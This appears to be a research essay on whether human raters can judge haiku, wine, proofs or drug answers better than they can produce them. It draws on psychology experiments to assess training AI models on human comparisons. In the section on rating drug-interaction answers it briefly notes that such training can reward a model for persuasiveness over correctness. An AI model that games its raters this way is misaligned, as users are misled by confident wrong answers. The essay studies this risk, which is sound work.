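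In a related study, Massolo and Traversi recorded each student's answer before the group met. They conclude that "truth wins" describes 79% of the group answers, better than any other rule they tried. But that figure includes many groups in which most members were already right, and any sensible rule predicts that those groups will be right. When just one member had been right, only 27% of the group answers were correct. Some of those members had probably guessed, since there were only two possible answers, and someone who has guessed has no argument to offer.

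### What a rater can use

The people who accepted a solution they could not find had a checkable answer, an argument to inspect, and a system of reasoning they already shared with whoever proposed it. Many also seem to have understood the solution well enough to produce others like it. In another experiment by Trouche and colleagues, 55 students solved the Linda puzzle after discussing it in groups, and 31 of them then solved two new puzzles of the same type on their own. These students could recognize a better answer than they had managed to produce, but it was still one they could understand.

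A rater who compares two worked answers to a mathematics problem can have all three of these aids if she knows enough mathematics to follow the steps. Her comparisons could then teach a model to solve problems she would not have solved. But students often misjudge proofs in their own subject, and for many mathematics problems developers now use automatic checks instead of raters.

Comparing two answers about whether a pair of drugs is safe to take together is harder than judging a solution to a logic puzzle. A pharmacist could say which answer is correct, but the rater may not have the information. She can see whether a conclusion follows from the reasons given, but not whether the reasons are true. Both answers will probably give reasons in the same assured tone. In the puzzle experiments, by contrast, Trouche and colleagues removed signs of confidence, and the wrong arguments came from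 people who had made an honest mistake. Training a model to win comparisons rewards it for being persuasive, whether or not it is right.

A rater choosing between two haikus about paperclips has no answer to check, no agreed rules beyond the syllable count, and usually no accompanying argument for why either haiku is good. If she can tell that one is better than anything she could write, she has to rely on her own sense of what sounds good.

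## Hearing wrong notes and seeing bad drawings without being able to do better

Singing accuracy, unlike the quality of a haiku, can be measured with software. Psychologists can therefore check whether people who sing badly also hear badly, as the term "tone deaf" assumes.

### Singing off key while hearing normally

Pfordresher and Brown (2007) tested singing and hearing in the same people. In their first experiment, 79 students in Texas with no musical training listened to a synthesised voice singing four notes and sang them back on the syllable "da". Software measured how far each sung note was from its target. Ten students (13%) were off by more than a semitone (the distance between neighbouring keys on a piano) on average, and the researchers classed them as poor-pitch singers.

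Forty of the students, including six of the poor singers, then heard pairs of plain tones and said whether the two were the same. The poor singers did about as well as the others at every size of pitch difference, and hearing and singing were practically uncorrelated across the forty. One poor singer heard badly, but eight students who needed a difference of more than 50 cents to notice it reliably sang as accurately as everyone else.

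The first experiment was flawed because some of the women had to imitate a man's voice. One of them came back, copied a female voice and was no longer a poor-pitch singer. In the second experiment, Pfordresher and Brown chose notes around a comfortable pitch for each of 45 students in Buffalo. Seven students (16%) still missed every note except, in some cases, the comfortable one. Their average error was 229 cents, compared with 30 cents for seven good singers. Asked which of two tones was higher, the poor singers were right 72% of the time and the good singers 79%, a difference that could be due to chance. Groups of seven are too small to rule out a modest difference in hearing. But Dalla Bella, Giguère and Peretz (2007), in *Singing proficiency in the general population*, also found two people who kept singing wrong notes even at a slow tempo but had unimpaired pitch perception.

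This is an unusually clear example of a generation–verification gap, because both abilities are measured in cents. Someone who notices an error of 50 cents but sings 229 cents off can hear mistakes much smaller than her own. By comparing a machine's attempts at a tune, she could probably teach it to sing far more accurately than she does. She could not help it choose between an attempt that was 30 cents off and one that was 10 cents off, because her judging limit would be about 50 cents. Telling two tones apart is only a small part of judging a performance, and these experiments did not test whether poor singers can recognise good phrasing.

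People's opinions of their own singing were a poor guide to either ability. Of 1,105 students who filled in a questionnaire, 59% said they could not imitate a melody. Pfordresher and Brown recruited about half of their Texas group from people who said this, expecting to find more poor singers, but only 10% of them were poor singers, compared with 15% of the others.

### Why poor singers miss the note

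Pfordresher and Brown found little sign that poor singing comes from weak control of the muscles. Five poor singers and three good ones slid their voices from their lowest comfortable note to their highest and back, and both groups covered a little under an octave on average. The poor singers' mistakes were also too regular to be explained by clumsiness. In the first experiment, each tended to be consistently sharp or flat, and nearly all made the steps between notes too small. They usually got the direction right, going up when the tune went up.

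Pfordresher and Brown concluded that poor singers have trouble translating a heard pitch into the right setting of the voice. These singers became less accurate when the correct notes were played as they sang, perhaps because they mistranslated those notes too. A listener can reject a note just by knowing that it is wrong, but a singer also has to know how to correct it.

### Singing what one cannot hear

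According to the review *Acquired and congenital disorders of sung performance*, about 4% of people have congenital amusia, or literal tone deafness. They have trouble hearing differences in pitch, although their hearing is otherwise normal. If singing depended on the same perception that people use to judge it, everyone with amusia should sing badly.

In 2008 Psyche Loui and colleagues reported that tone-deaf people could reproduce the direction of a pitch change with their voices when they could not say whether the pitch had gone up or down. *The Linked Dual Representation model of vocal perception and production* describes another study, which found that three of eleven people with amusia sang the intervals of a well-known song correctly. One of the three could do it without the words, though most people with amusia manage only a few notes without them.

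These people are exceptions. Most people with amusia sing poorly, and the same review concludes that perception and singing are moderately correlated overall. In *Perceptual pitch deficits coexist with pitch production difficulties in music*, a study of Mandarin speakers, people with amusia sang pitches and pitch direction less accurately than others, but they imitated the tones that distinguish Mandarin words with perfect intelligibility. Through years of speaking the language, they may have learned to control pitch in speech in a way that did not help them judge pitch consciously.

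So people can also produce better than they judge. A developer would learn less from asking such a person to compare two recordings than from recording her singing. Something similar may be true of a fluent writer who judges her own sentences well but picks the worse of two paragraphs when asked to compare them, though the singing experiments don't show how common that is.

### Why most people cannot draw what they see

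Drawing is slower than singing, and people can look at what they have drawn and correct it, but most adults still cannot draw a convincing likeness. In 1997 Dale Cohen and Susan Bennett tested four possible reasons. *The genesis of errors in drawing*, by Chamberlain and Wagemans, summarises them. People might misperceive the object, choose the wrong parts of it to draw, lack the necessary hand control, or misperceive their own drawing and so miss its mistakes.

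Cohen and Bennett had people draw a photograph, trace it, draw a copy of a tracing, and trace a tracing. People made much smaller errors when they traced, and tracing also takes a steady hand, so poor hand control could explain very little of the error in their drawings. People who overestimated their own accuracy more were no worse at drawing, which suggested that misjudging the result was not a major cause either. By elimination, Cohen and Bennett concluded that people draw inaccurately mainly because they misperceive the object.

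That conclusion makes drawing a doubtful example of good judgment without skill. If people draw a face badly because they see it wrongly, they may also be poor judges of whether someone else's drawing resembles it. For example, a door seen from an angle looks more rectangular than its image on the retina, so a person may draw it too rectangular. In *How Shape Constancy Relates to Drawing Accuracy*, Cohen and Jones found that students who made smaller errors of this kind when matching outlines to photographs of a window also drew more accurately. Two later studies that Chamberlain and Wagemans describe did not find this relationship.

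Hertzmann and Fan (2026) dispute the 1997 conclusion in *Artists' Drawing Strategies Serve to Overcome Visual Processing Limitations*. They argue that copying is hard because people see detail only near the centre of their gaze and remember little of it when they look away. Someone copying a picture therefore has to transfer it to the page in small pieces, which Hertzmann and Fan compare to moving water between two pots with a leaky teacup. A critic who sees the picture and the finished drawing side by side has to remember much less, so on this account people could well judge drawings better than they draw.

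Noticing mistakes also seems to matter more than Cohen and Bennett thought. Chamberlain and Wagemans cite a 2015 experiment in which people who were better at spotting changes in both the object and their own drawing drew better. In an experiment that Hertzmann and Fan describe, people who could see the original but not their own drawing got the details right but put them in the wrong places. If people judge and correct their work as they go, better judgment should lead to better drawing, and the gap between the two abilities should stay small.

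Untrained people do agree about which drawings are better. Cohen and Jones asked 48 students with no art training to draw photographs of faces, and another 51 untrained students to rate how accurate the drawings were. The reliability of the ratings, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.97. But that figure is for the average of all 51 critics. The usual formula is

$$\alpha = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

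where k is the number of critics and r is the average correlation between two of them. With 51 critics, a reliability of 0.97 implies a correlation of only about 0.4 between any two. A developer who collected one opinion per drawing would get much noisier data than the headline figure suggests.

The ratings probably have some validity too, since Chamberlain and Wagemans report that people's ratings of accuracy correlate with measurements of the shapes drawn. But the critics were rating drawings by students much like themselves. They could tell poor work from average work, an ability that helps remove bad answers from training. The experiment did not test whether they could also tell a good professional portrait from an excellent one.

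### Predicting whether a free throw will go in

Years of watching might make up for a lack of practice. Aglioti, Cesari and colleagues tested this in *Action anticipation and motor resonance in elite basketball players* (2008) with ten professional players from the Italian league, ten expert watchers (five coaches and five sports journalists) and ten students who had never played. All three groups watched films of a professional taking free throws, half of which went in. The ball left the player's hand 0.78 seconds into the film, and each film stopped at one of ten points between 0.43 and 1.62 seconds. Viewers predicted the outcome by answering "in", "out" or "I don't know".

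| Group | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Length of film at which correct answers overtook "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 66.7% | 3.8% | 29.5% | 0.57 seconds |
| Coaches and journalists | 43.8% | 16.9% | 39.3% | 0.71 seconds |
| Students | 40.4% | 10.2% | 49.4% | 0.78 seconds |

The percentages are averages over all ten lengths. Players could often predict the result about a fifth of a second before the ball left the shooter's hand. The coaches and journalists watched about eight hours of basketball a week, slightly more than the players spent training, yet they were not significantly more accurate than the students at any length. The coaches and journalists were willing to guess earlier, but when they gave an answer, they were right 72% of the time, compared with 95% for the players.

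To look for an explanation in the brain, Aglioti and colleagues applied magnetic pulses to the area that controls movement and measured how strongly muscles in the viewers' hands and forearms responded. In both the players and the expert watchers, the muscles responded more strongly during films of basketball than during films of football. Only the players responded differently to shots that would miss, and only in a hand muscle at the moment the ball left the shooter's fingers. At that moment, the angle of the shooter's little finger was the only measured difference between successful shots and misses. The players seem to have used their own knowledge of the movement to read the shooter's.

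Some of the players' advantage could come from selection, since people who are good at reading movements may be more likely to become professionals. Aglioti and colleagues cite better evidence that practice helps, an experiment in which people who learned an unfamiliar movement became better at recognising it by sight, even if they could not see themselves practising. The comparison with watchers does not cleanly separate playing from watching, because the coaches had once played, though they had stopped about nine years earlier on average. Either their ability to read a shot had faded without practice or it had never matched the professionals'.

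According to *The Effect of Judgement Bias on Cue Utilization for Shot Prediction*, several later studies found that players predict better than novices only when the shot goes in, which suggests that players are biased towards expecting success. This bias alone cannot explain the 2008 figures. Half the shots missed, so someone who simply favoured "in" would have been wrong about half the time, but the players were wrong less than 4% of the time.

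When the films ran until the ball was close to the basket, the coaches, journalists and students made almost no errors either. Anyone can judge a shot after seeing where the ball goes, but playing experience helps before then. A rater comparing two treatment plans or business plans is in the harder position, because she has to choose before anyone has followed either plan. The basketball results suggest that developers should prefer raters who have done the work themselves to people who have spent as long reading about it.

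### Why a writer's answer falls short

People who sing badly can still judge singing well if they hear the notes correctly but can't reproduce them, though their judgment suffers if they mishear the notes. Research has not settled how much of the difficulty of drawing comes from misperceiving the subject. A contractor who writes a poor haiku about paperclips has no trouble with the physical act of writing, so it would be useful to know what else made the haiku poor.

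A haiku writer may sense that her last line is flat but be unable to think of a better one, like a poor-pitch singer who can hear wrong notes. Comparing finished haikus then lets her use a standard that her own writing does not meet. But if she thinks the flat line is good, she will probably approve of the same fault in a model's haiku, much as a student who misunderstands a subject may approve of a wrong answer.

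Unlike a singer, a writer who notices a flat line can also cross it out and try again. With enough time, her writing should reflect much of her judgment, provided she eventually thinks of something better. A weakness in a haiku she wrote in five minutes is therefore little evidence of poor judgment. If the weakness is still there after an afternoon of revision, it is more likely to be one she cannot see.

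A developer could check whether contractors judge haiku better than they write them. An experienced poet could repair a haiku by each contractor, and a few weeks later the developer could show the contractors both versions of their own poems without saying which was the original. If they usually chose the repaired version, they could judge better than they had written. If they usually preferred the original, collecting more of their comparisons would teach the model to make the same mistakes.

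## Expert and ordinary judges of wine, jam and poems

Using a poet's repairs to test contractors assumes that the poet can tell when one haiku is better than another. Software can check whether someone sang a note correctly, but no instrument measures the quality of a haiku, a wine or a jar of jam. Researchers have therefore mostly studied whether experts repeat their own judgments and agree with one another, and whether ordinary people prefer what the experts prefer.

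### Learning to judge from examples

Connoisseurship is skill in judging quality that people acquire through exposure to many examples, often without being able to state the rules they follow. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, argued in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) that people learn to taste wine, grade tea or diagnose an illness by going through case after case under the guidance of someone who already can. In one of his examples, a medical student taking a course on chest X-rays at first sees only the shadows of the heart and ribs, and suspects that the specialists are imagining the rest. After some weeks of looking and listening, he begins to see the details they are talking about. Polanyi later summed up the idea as "we can know more than we can tell."

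David Hume asked in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) whose judgment should count when people disagree about a poem. He chose critics with good sense and fine perception who have practised, compared many works and put prejudice aside. He thought such people were rare, and that their joint verdict was the standard of taste. To show that fine perception is real, Hume borrowed a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a barrel, and one detects a hint of leather, the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather strap.

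If Polanyi and Hume are right, people learn to judge through practice at tasting, reading and comparing. Someone could read haiku for twenty years, never write one, and judge them very well. The generation–verification gap would be large in people with this kind of practice and perhaps absent in everyone else. A contractor hired by an AI developer for general writing ability has probably read few haiku, and so may be no better at judging them than at writing them.

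In the *Politics*, Aristotle argues that people can judge the products of some arts without being able to make them. The person who lives in a house judges it better than the builder does, and the diner judges a feast better than the cook does. He is discussing whether ordinary citizens should elect officials and hold them to account, and he is answering the objection that only a doctor can judge whether another doctor has treated a patient properly. He also thinks that a crowd judges music and poetry better than a single person does, because different people notice different parts of a work.

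The householder finds out whether the roof leaks, which the builder may not know, and a dinner that nobody enjoys has failed whatever the cook thinks of it. It is less clear that a poem has a user in this sense. Aristotle also says that people who have studied an art without practising it can judge it as well as practitioners do. Those people resemble Hume's critics.

### Wine judges who contradict themselves

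Judges at wine competitions have the kind of experience that Polanyi had in mind. Hodgson (2008), in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, tested whether they judge the same wine consistently. Between 65 and 70 judges took part each year from 2005 to 2008, in panels of four. Each panel received a series of 30 wines that included three samples poured from the same bottle.

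About one judge in ten gave the three samples scores that all fell within a single medal category. Another one in ten sometimes scored the same wine anywhere from bronze to gold. The judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked, which is more encouraging for a developer who mainly wants raters to weed out bad answers than for one who wants them to pick the best of several good ones.

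Different competitions also disagree. In *An Analysis of the Concordance Among 13 U.S. Wine Competitions* (Hodgson, 2009), 2,440 wines had entered more than three competitions, and 47% of them won a gold medal somewhere. Of those gold-medal wines, 84% received no award at all in another competition. Winning gold at one competition did not change a wine's chance of winning gold at the next. Random awards could produce a similar number of winners. If four competitions each gave gold to 15% of their entries by lottery, the proportion of wines with at least one gold would be

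$$1-(1-0.15)^4 \approx 48\%$$

Judges at different competitions may have different tastes, so disagreement between competitions does not prove that anyone was guessing. Different tastes cannot explain why one judge gives the same wine different scores. But a judge who scores 30 wines in a row may get tired, and each glass can affect the taste of the next. Choosing between two glasses might also be easier than scoring each one, so these results may understate how well the same people would do in a simple comparison.

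In *How Expert are "Expert" Wine Judges?* (2009), Hodgson suggested that an expert should reach a weighted kappa of at least 0.7. Weighted kappa is a measure of agreement that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. A value of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Fewer than 30% of the judges in two studies reached 0.7.

A judge who gives the same wine a bronze and a gold cannot be tracking its quality closely, however quality is defined. Qualifications and experience evidently did not prevent this. A developer who pays expert raters could use Hodgson's method to check their consistency, having them judge some pairs more than once without telling them.

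### Blind tastings by trained and untrained drinkers

Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues (2008), in *Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?*, compared wine ratings with price. They analysed 6,175 ratings from 17 blind tastings in the United States, in which 506 volunteers tasted 523 wines costing $1.65 to $150 a bottle. Neither the taster nor the person pouring knew anything about a wine except its colour. Before discussing a wine with anyone, tasters rated it as bad, okay, good or great, which the researchers coded from 1 to 4. About 12% of the tasters had some training, such as a sommelier course.

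The researchers fitted one line for untrained tasters and another for trained ones:

$$\text{untrained rating} = 2.337 - 0.048\,\ln(\text{price})$$

$$\text{trained rating} = 1.889 + 0.090\,\ln(\text{price})$$

Untrained tasters liked expensive wines slightly less. In the fitted model, their average rating falls from 2.23 for a $10 bottle to 2.12 for a $100 bottle, while that of trained tasters rises from 2.10 to 2.30. The two groups would give the same average rating to a bottle costing about $26. The downward slope for untrained tasters is unlikely to be due to chance, but Goldstein and colleagues leave open whether the slope for trained tasters is really positive, since chance could produce one that steep about one time in ten. Price and training together explained only about half of one per cent of the variation in individual ratings.

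Some untrained drinkers may not have been able to taste the difference. Goldstein and colleagues describe two experiments in which Roman Weil gave people three glasses, two of one wine and one of another, and asked them to pick the odd one out. The first compared wines from a good and a bad year, and the second compared a producer's regular and reserve bottlings. In both, one wine cost roughly ten times as much as the other. People were right 41% and 40% of the time, when guessing would give 33%. After correcting for lucky guesses, only about one person in nine could tell the wines apart.

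Even the people who picked correctly were about as likely to prefer the cheaper wine as the more expensive one. Most of them had guessed, though, so even a strong preference among those who tasted a difference would have been diluted. If all of those people had preferred the better wine and the guessers had split evenly, only about 64% of those who picked correctly would have preferred it. Weil's experiments are better evidence that untrained people could not taste the difference than that they disliked what experts like.

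Price is also a doubtful measure of quality. Goldstein and colleagues cite research showing that the critic Robert Parker's ratings raise the price of Bordeaux. Trained drinkers may have learned to taste something that others miss, or they may have learned which flavours critics reward. People who taste unusually well may also be more likely to take a wine course. The tastings cannot distinguish between these explanations. The same doubt applies to the professional basketball players who judged shots better than coaches did.

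### Jam, and what happens when people explain their choices

Most people have far more experience with strawberry jam than with $100 wine. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 college students taste different brands of jam and compared their preferences with experts' ratings. According to *Paralysis of Analysis*, a marketing blog's account of the version in Jonah Lehrer's *How We Decide*, the ratings of students who simply tasted five jams correlated at 0.55 with the experts'. That is good agreement for untrained tasters.

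Wilson and Schooler asked other students to analyse why they felt as they did about the jams, and those students agreed less with the experts. JoVE's *Thinking Too Much Impairs Decision-Making*, a teaching summary of the experiment, gives the researchers' explanation that analysing reasons drew attention to noticeable but unimportant features. Someone who has to say why she likes a jam may mention the lumps of fruit because they are easy to describe, and then rate lumpy jams higher than she otherwise would.

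In a second experiment, Wilson and Schooler compared 243 students' preferences for college courses with expert opinion. They asked some students to analyse the reasons for their preferences and others to evaluate every attribute of every course. Both exercises reduced agreement with the experts. Wilson and Schooler suggest that considering many attributes makes judgments more moderate, so people distinguish less between good and bad options.

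Polanyi's view of connoisseurship would lead one to expect this. If people can taste more than they can put into words, asking them for reasons may lead them to judge by what they can describe. Wine experts' descriptions also seem to leave out part of what people can taste. In another of Weil's experiments, even people who had picked out the odd glass did no better than chance at matching a critic's description to the right wine.

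Analysing their reasons also made students' choices worse by their own standard. The students who gave reasons may have been right about the jam and the experts wrong, and Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) acknowledge that a changed preference could be better informed. They therefore let students choose a poster to take home and asked them about it a few weeks later. Those who had analysed their reasons before choosing were less satisfied with their poster.

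AI developers sometimes ask raters to justify their choices, partly to discourage careless clicking. This probably helps with mathematics problems, since an argument can show that an answer is right, as it did in the logic puzzles. But when raters explain why they prefer one haiku to another, they are usually guessing about their own taste. A rater who has to justify her choice may pick the poem with the correct syllable count or the obvious metaphor, because these features are easy to cite.

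When the request is a matter of taste, a developer could have raters choose first and give reasons afterwards, if at all. A rubric that makes a rater score each haiku on eight criteria resembles Wilson and Schooler's instruction to evaluate every attribute. But their participants were students choosing for themselves, and raters judging text for strangers may respond differently. A developer could test this by asking only half the raters for reasons and comparing both halves' choices with those of a panel of poets.

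### Poets and students rating the same haiku

Psychologists often measure creativity with the consensual assessment technique, which Teresa Amabile introduced in 1982. People make something, such as a collage or a story, and experts in that field independently rate how creative each piece is compared with the others. Researchers give the experts no rubric or training in how to rate, and don't ask them to explain their ratings. The reliability of the averaged ratings typically exceeds 0.70 and often reaches the 0.90s.

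Experts are expensive, so researchers have wondered whether students could judge in their place. The psychologist David Perkins gave a reason to think they could when he wrote in 1981 that most people's "critical abilities are more advanced than productive abilities". Philip Johnson-Laird called this the central paradox of creativity. Training AI on human comparisons rests on the same psychological premise.

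Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008), in *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*, tested it on SciFaiku, a haiku-like form with three short lines and a science-fiction theme. They gave 205 college students about ten minutes each to write a poem. Ten published poets and 106 other students then rated the poems for creativity from 1 to 6.

The poets' average ratings had a reliability of 0.83. The students' had a reliability of 0.94, but only because there were so many students; for groups of ten, it was 0.58. The formula used for the ratings of drawings gives a correlation of about 0.33 between any two poets and 0.12 between any two students.

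The correlation between the poets' averages and the students' averages was only 0.22. A standard formula turns a correlation ρ into something closer to pairwise accuracy, if both sets of ratings roughly follow a bell curve. The chance that they put two randomly chosen poems in the same order is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

A correlation of 0.22 implies that, given two of the poems, the student crowd and the poets would prefer the same one about 57% of the time, when chance alone would give 50%. A single student would agree with the poets' average about 52% of the time, and two poets would agree with each other about 61% of the time. Leike's figure for people comparing assistant answers was 70 to 80%, but those answers probably differed more in quality than the 205 ten-minute poems did.

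Random error explains little of the disagreement between the two groups, since correcting for the unreliability of both averages raises the correlation only to about 0.24. The students shared a standard that differed from the poets'. A crowd of 106 people who have read little poetry may all miss the same parts of a poem, whereas Aristotle expected a crowd to judge poetry well because each person notices a different part.

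The students also gave higher ratings, averaging 4.47 against the poets' 3.09. Kaufman and colleagues attribute this to the poets' higher standards. But the instructions asked everyone to spread the poems evenly over the six levels, which would have produced an average of about 3.5. The published results also include a student average of 6.88 for one poem on a scale that ended at 6, so either the students' data or the researchers' processing of it contains an error. That makes the difference in ratings hard to interpret, though it need not affect how the students ranked the poems.

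The students rated work by people much like them, and the poets rated work well below their own, so neither group judged poems that were better than they could write. The result still counts against the premise, because if students cannot see what poets see in other students' haiku, they are unlikely to see it in excellent ones.

### Short stories, and people with a little training

In *Expertise, Domains, and the Consensual Assessment Technique* (2009), the same researchers, Kaufman, Baer and Cole, had ten published writers and 106 students rate short stories that the 205 students had also written in ten minutes. This time the student raters agreed much more closely with the experts.

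| Work | Reliability of ten experts | Reliability of ten students | Correlation between expert and student averages | Pairs the two averages would put in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science-fiction haiku | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.22 | 57% |
| Short stories | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 75% |

Students agreed with one another no more about stories than about haiku, so the improvement came from their judging by a standard closer to the experts'. A single student would still have agreed with the writers' average on only about 58% of pairs.

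Kaufman, Baer and Cole suggest that students do better with stories because they read more fiction than poetry. The researchers did not measure how much anyone read, and comparing two kinds of writing cannot rule out other explanations. For example, stories written in ten minutes may differ in ways anyone can see, such as whether the plot makes sense, while a three-line poem gives a reader little to judge.

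Familiarity would also explain why students agreed with experts about jam, and why untrained drinkers disagreed with trained ones about expensive wine. The wine judges who gave one bottle several different medals had an unrelated problem, low reliability, which more judgments or better-chosen judges can remedy. The students' disagreement with the poets was more like a shared bias. To correct it, a developer would have to hire different people or train the ones available.

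People with a modest amount of relevant experience seem to judge stories much as professional writers do. In *Furious Activity vs. Understanding* (Kaufman, Baer and colleagues, 2013), 41 people with some connection to the field, including English teachers, trainee teachers and students researching creativity, rated the same stories as the professionals. Their average ratings correlated 0.89 with the professionals', and the lowest correlation among their four groups was 0.77. For random groups of ten ordinary students, the average correlation was 0.56 and the lowest was 0.22. The more experienced raters resemble Aristotle's educated layman, who has studied an art without practising it.

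In that paper's second experiment, 15 professional engineers, 31 first-year engineering students and 274 psychology students rated pictures of five mousetrap designs. The engineers' ratings of overall creativity correlated at 0.52 with the engineering students' and 0.29 with the psychology students'. On whether a trap would do its job, the correlations were 0.78 and 0.79, so people with no engineering background did as well as those with a little. On whether a design opened up new ways of thinking about the problem, the engineering students' ratings were almost uncorrelated with the engineers' (0.02).

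This is roughly what Aristotle would have predicted. A householder can tell whether a house keeps the rain out but may not know whether its design is original. But correlations over five items are very unstable, and some random groups of ten psychology students ranked the traps in almost the opposite order from the engineers. Nobody tested the traps on mice, so the engineers' opinion of which would work served as the standard, even though a test could have provided a better one.

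Training may help inexperienced judges. Kaufman, Baer and Cole describe a 2005 experiment in which Dollinger and Shafran briefly trained five people with psychology backgrounds by showing them drawings along with artists' ratings. The trainees then rated 20 drawings, and their ratings correlated with the artists' at 0.87 for quality and 0.90 for creativity. The experiment had no untrained comparison group, so the five might have agreed with the artists without training. Still, a developer could try this at little expense by showing contractors fifty pairs of haiku with a poet's choices before asking for their own.

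### What "better" means without an outside measure

All these comparisons use experts' judgments as the standard for everyone else's, which leaves the question of what makes the experts right. Kaufman and Baer (2012) answer in *Beyond New and Appropriate* that experts' collective opinion defines creativity in a field at a given time, and that there is "no higher court of appeal" except other experts. They accept that later generations may overrule today's experts. Hume held a similar view but put more weight on works that people still admire after centuries and in different countries.

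The definition has the awkward consequence that a panel of experts is automatically valid if its members agree with one another. The 2008 poem study includes a warning that experts may share an inappropriate standard or a biased agenda. Agreement also depends on which experts a researcher asks. In Maud Hickey's study of children's musical compositions, three composers did not agree with one another well enough for her to use their ratings, while music teachers agreed with one another and with music theorists. Three composers are too few to say much about composers in general, but being able to write music evidently did not give these three a common standard for judging it.

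Popularity is another possible standard. *Furious Activity vs. Understanding* cites research on films in which critics' ratings correlated 0.43 with college students' ratings and 0.72 with those of users of the film website IMDb. Kaufman and colleagues point out that a studio trying to predict ticket sales may learn more from the students than from the critics. The two groups are answering different questions, so neither is mistaken about the film. The same choice between groups arises when ordinary readers and professionals disagree about fiction or poems written by AI.

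A developer who hires people to compare haiku must also choose whose preferences define a better one, and the argument for training on comparisons depends on that choice. If the better haiku is the one the rater prefers, she cannot be wrong, and she reaches the limit of her judgment only when she no longer has a preference. Training can then produce haiku that she likes more than her own, which is a real achievement if she is the customer. If the better haiku is the one experienced poets would prefer, she can be wrong about every pair without noticing. Based on the science-fiction haiku results, an ordinary student would be wrong almost half the time.

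## Students who cannot tell correct work from incorrect

A student who disagrees with poets about a haiku may have different taste, but in grammar, logic, physics and mathematics, answers are right or wrong. A student who prefers the wrong one has made a mistake, probably because she lacks some piece of knowledge. The strongest psychological objection to training on comparisons is that people may need the same knowledge to judge an answer as to write one. Someone who does not know a rule of grammar would then break it in her own sentences and approve when a model breaks it too.

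Kruger and Dunning (1999) argued in *Unskilled and Unaware of It* that the skills people need to do something well are often the same skills they need to recognise when they or anyone else has done it well. The paper is famous for reporting that the least able people overestimate themselves, but its claim about judging other people's work matters more for raters.

### Grading other people's grammar

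Kruger and Dunning gave 84 Cornell students a 20-question grammar test. Each question showed a sentence with part underlined, and students chose whether to keep that part or replace it with one of four rewordings. The 17 students in the bottom quarter got 9.2 questions right on average, and the 19 in the top quarter got 16.4. Four to six weeks later, both groups came back and graded five classmates' tests, estimating how many questions each classmate had answered correctly. The scores on those five tests had the same average and spread as the whole class's scores, so most of the tests were probably better than the low scorers' own.

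The low scorers' grades correlated with the real scores at 0.37 on average, and the high scorers' at 0.66. By the formula used for the haiku ratings, a low scorer would put two tests in the right order about 62% of the time and a high scorer about 73%. The low scorers' grades were off by about 3.5 questions per test and the high scorers' by about 1.8. These figures are rough, because each student graded only five tests and the difference between the correlations is barely statistically significant. But they suggest that people who know less grammar judge it less well, though still better than chance.

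A simple model helps to explain why a weak student can still grade somewhat better than chance. Suppose a grader has no answer key and marks a classmate's answer right whenever it matches her own. She gets a proportion p of the questions right herself. When she and the classmate are both wrong, they have made the same mistake with probability m. Then each extra question that the classmate gets right raises the grade by an average of

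$$p - (1-p)\,m$$

For a low scorer, p is 0.46. If wrong answers are spread evenly over the four wrong options, m is 0.25, and each extra correct answer on a test raises the grade she gives it by about a third of a point. For a high scorer, whose p is 0.82, the increase is almost 0.8 of a point. Both would tend to give better tests higher grades. But if everyone who gets a question wrong chooses the same tempting option, m is 1, and each extra correct answer lowers the grade the low scorer gives by 0.08 of a point, so she would tend to give better tests slightly lower grades. Kruger and Dunning did not report how often students shared a mistake, but on the logic puzzles most people's mistakes were the same.

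After seeing better work while grading, the low scorers looked at their own tests again and still placed themselves well above average. The high scorers raised their estimates of their own rank, apparently because they had not realised how many questions other people got wrong.

### Ten minutes of training in logic

In another experiment, Kruger and Dunning tested whether teaching people to do a task made them better at judging their own attempts. They gave 140 students ten versions of Wason's puzzle, which asks which cards to turn over to test a rule. The 37 students in the bottom quarter solved 0.3 of the ten on average but thought they had solved 5.5. Half of the 140 students, chosen at random, then spent about ten minutes on a packet that explained how to test such rules, while the others did an unrelated task. Everyone then marked each of their original answers as right or wrong.

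In the bottom quarter, students who had read the packet were accurate in marking 9.3 of their ten answers right or wrong, on average. Those who had not read it were accurate on 3.5, worse than tossing a coin. The trained students lowered their estimate of how many problems they had solved from 5.3 to 1.0, while the untrained students raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3.

The trained students' score of 9.3 is weak evidence that they could judge answers well. Someone who had solved almost none of the puzzles could have scored about 9.7 by marking every answer wrong, so these students only needed to learn that their method was mistaken. They did not have to pick out the good answers from a mixture, as a rater does. The packet also taught both solving and checking, so the experiment cannot show whether checking takes less knowledge than solving.

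The untrained students' score is more informative for AI training. They looked at wrong answers a second time, without an argument for the right ones, and approved most of them again. In the experiments by Trouche and colleagues, by contrast, many people who had made a mistake changed their minds after reading an argument for the right answer.

### What the statistical criticism affects

Most criticism of Kruger and Dunning concerns their finding that low scorers overestimate themselves. On their test of logical reasoning, students in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but placed their scores at the 62nd. Critics argue that much of this overestimate would appear even if low scorers were no worse than others at judging themselves.

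One reason low scorers seem to overestimate themselves is regression to the mean. When two measurements are only loosely related, people who are extreme on one tend to be less extreme on the other. If everyone guessed their own percentile at random, the bottom quarter would guess about 50 on average while ranking at about 12, and would seem to overestimate themselves by 38 points. *The Dunning-Kruger Effect is Autocorrelation*, a blog post, argues that the whole effect is a statistical artefact of this general kind. An overestimate is a person's guess minus their score, so for any given guess, a lower score makes it larger.

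The other reason is that most people think they are better than average. On the logical reasoning test, the average student claimed to be at the 61st percentile. If every student had claimed that, the bottom quarter would have overestimated themselves by 49 points, almost the 50 that Kruger and Dunning found. Scientific American notes that students did not do badly when they estimated how many answers they got right. The bottom and top quarters both guessed about 14 out of 20, while the bottom quarter had averaged about 10 and the top quarter about 17.

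None of this affects the grammar-grading experiment, because it compared the grades students gave other people's tests with those tests' actual scores, and didn't use students' ratings of themselves. Regression to the mean may even have made the difference between the groups look smaller than it was, since some students in the bottom quarter had probably just done worse than usual on the test.

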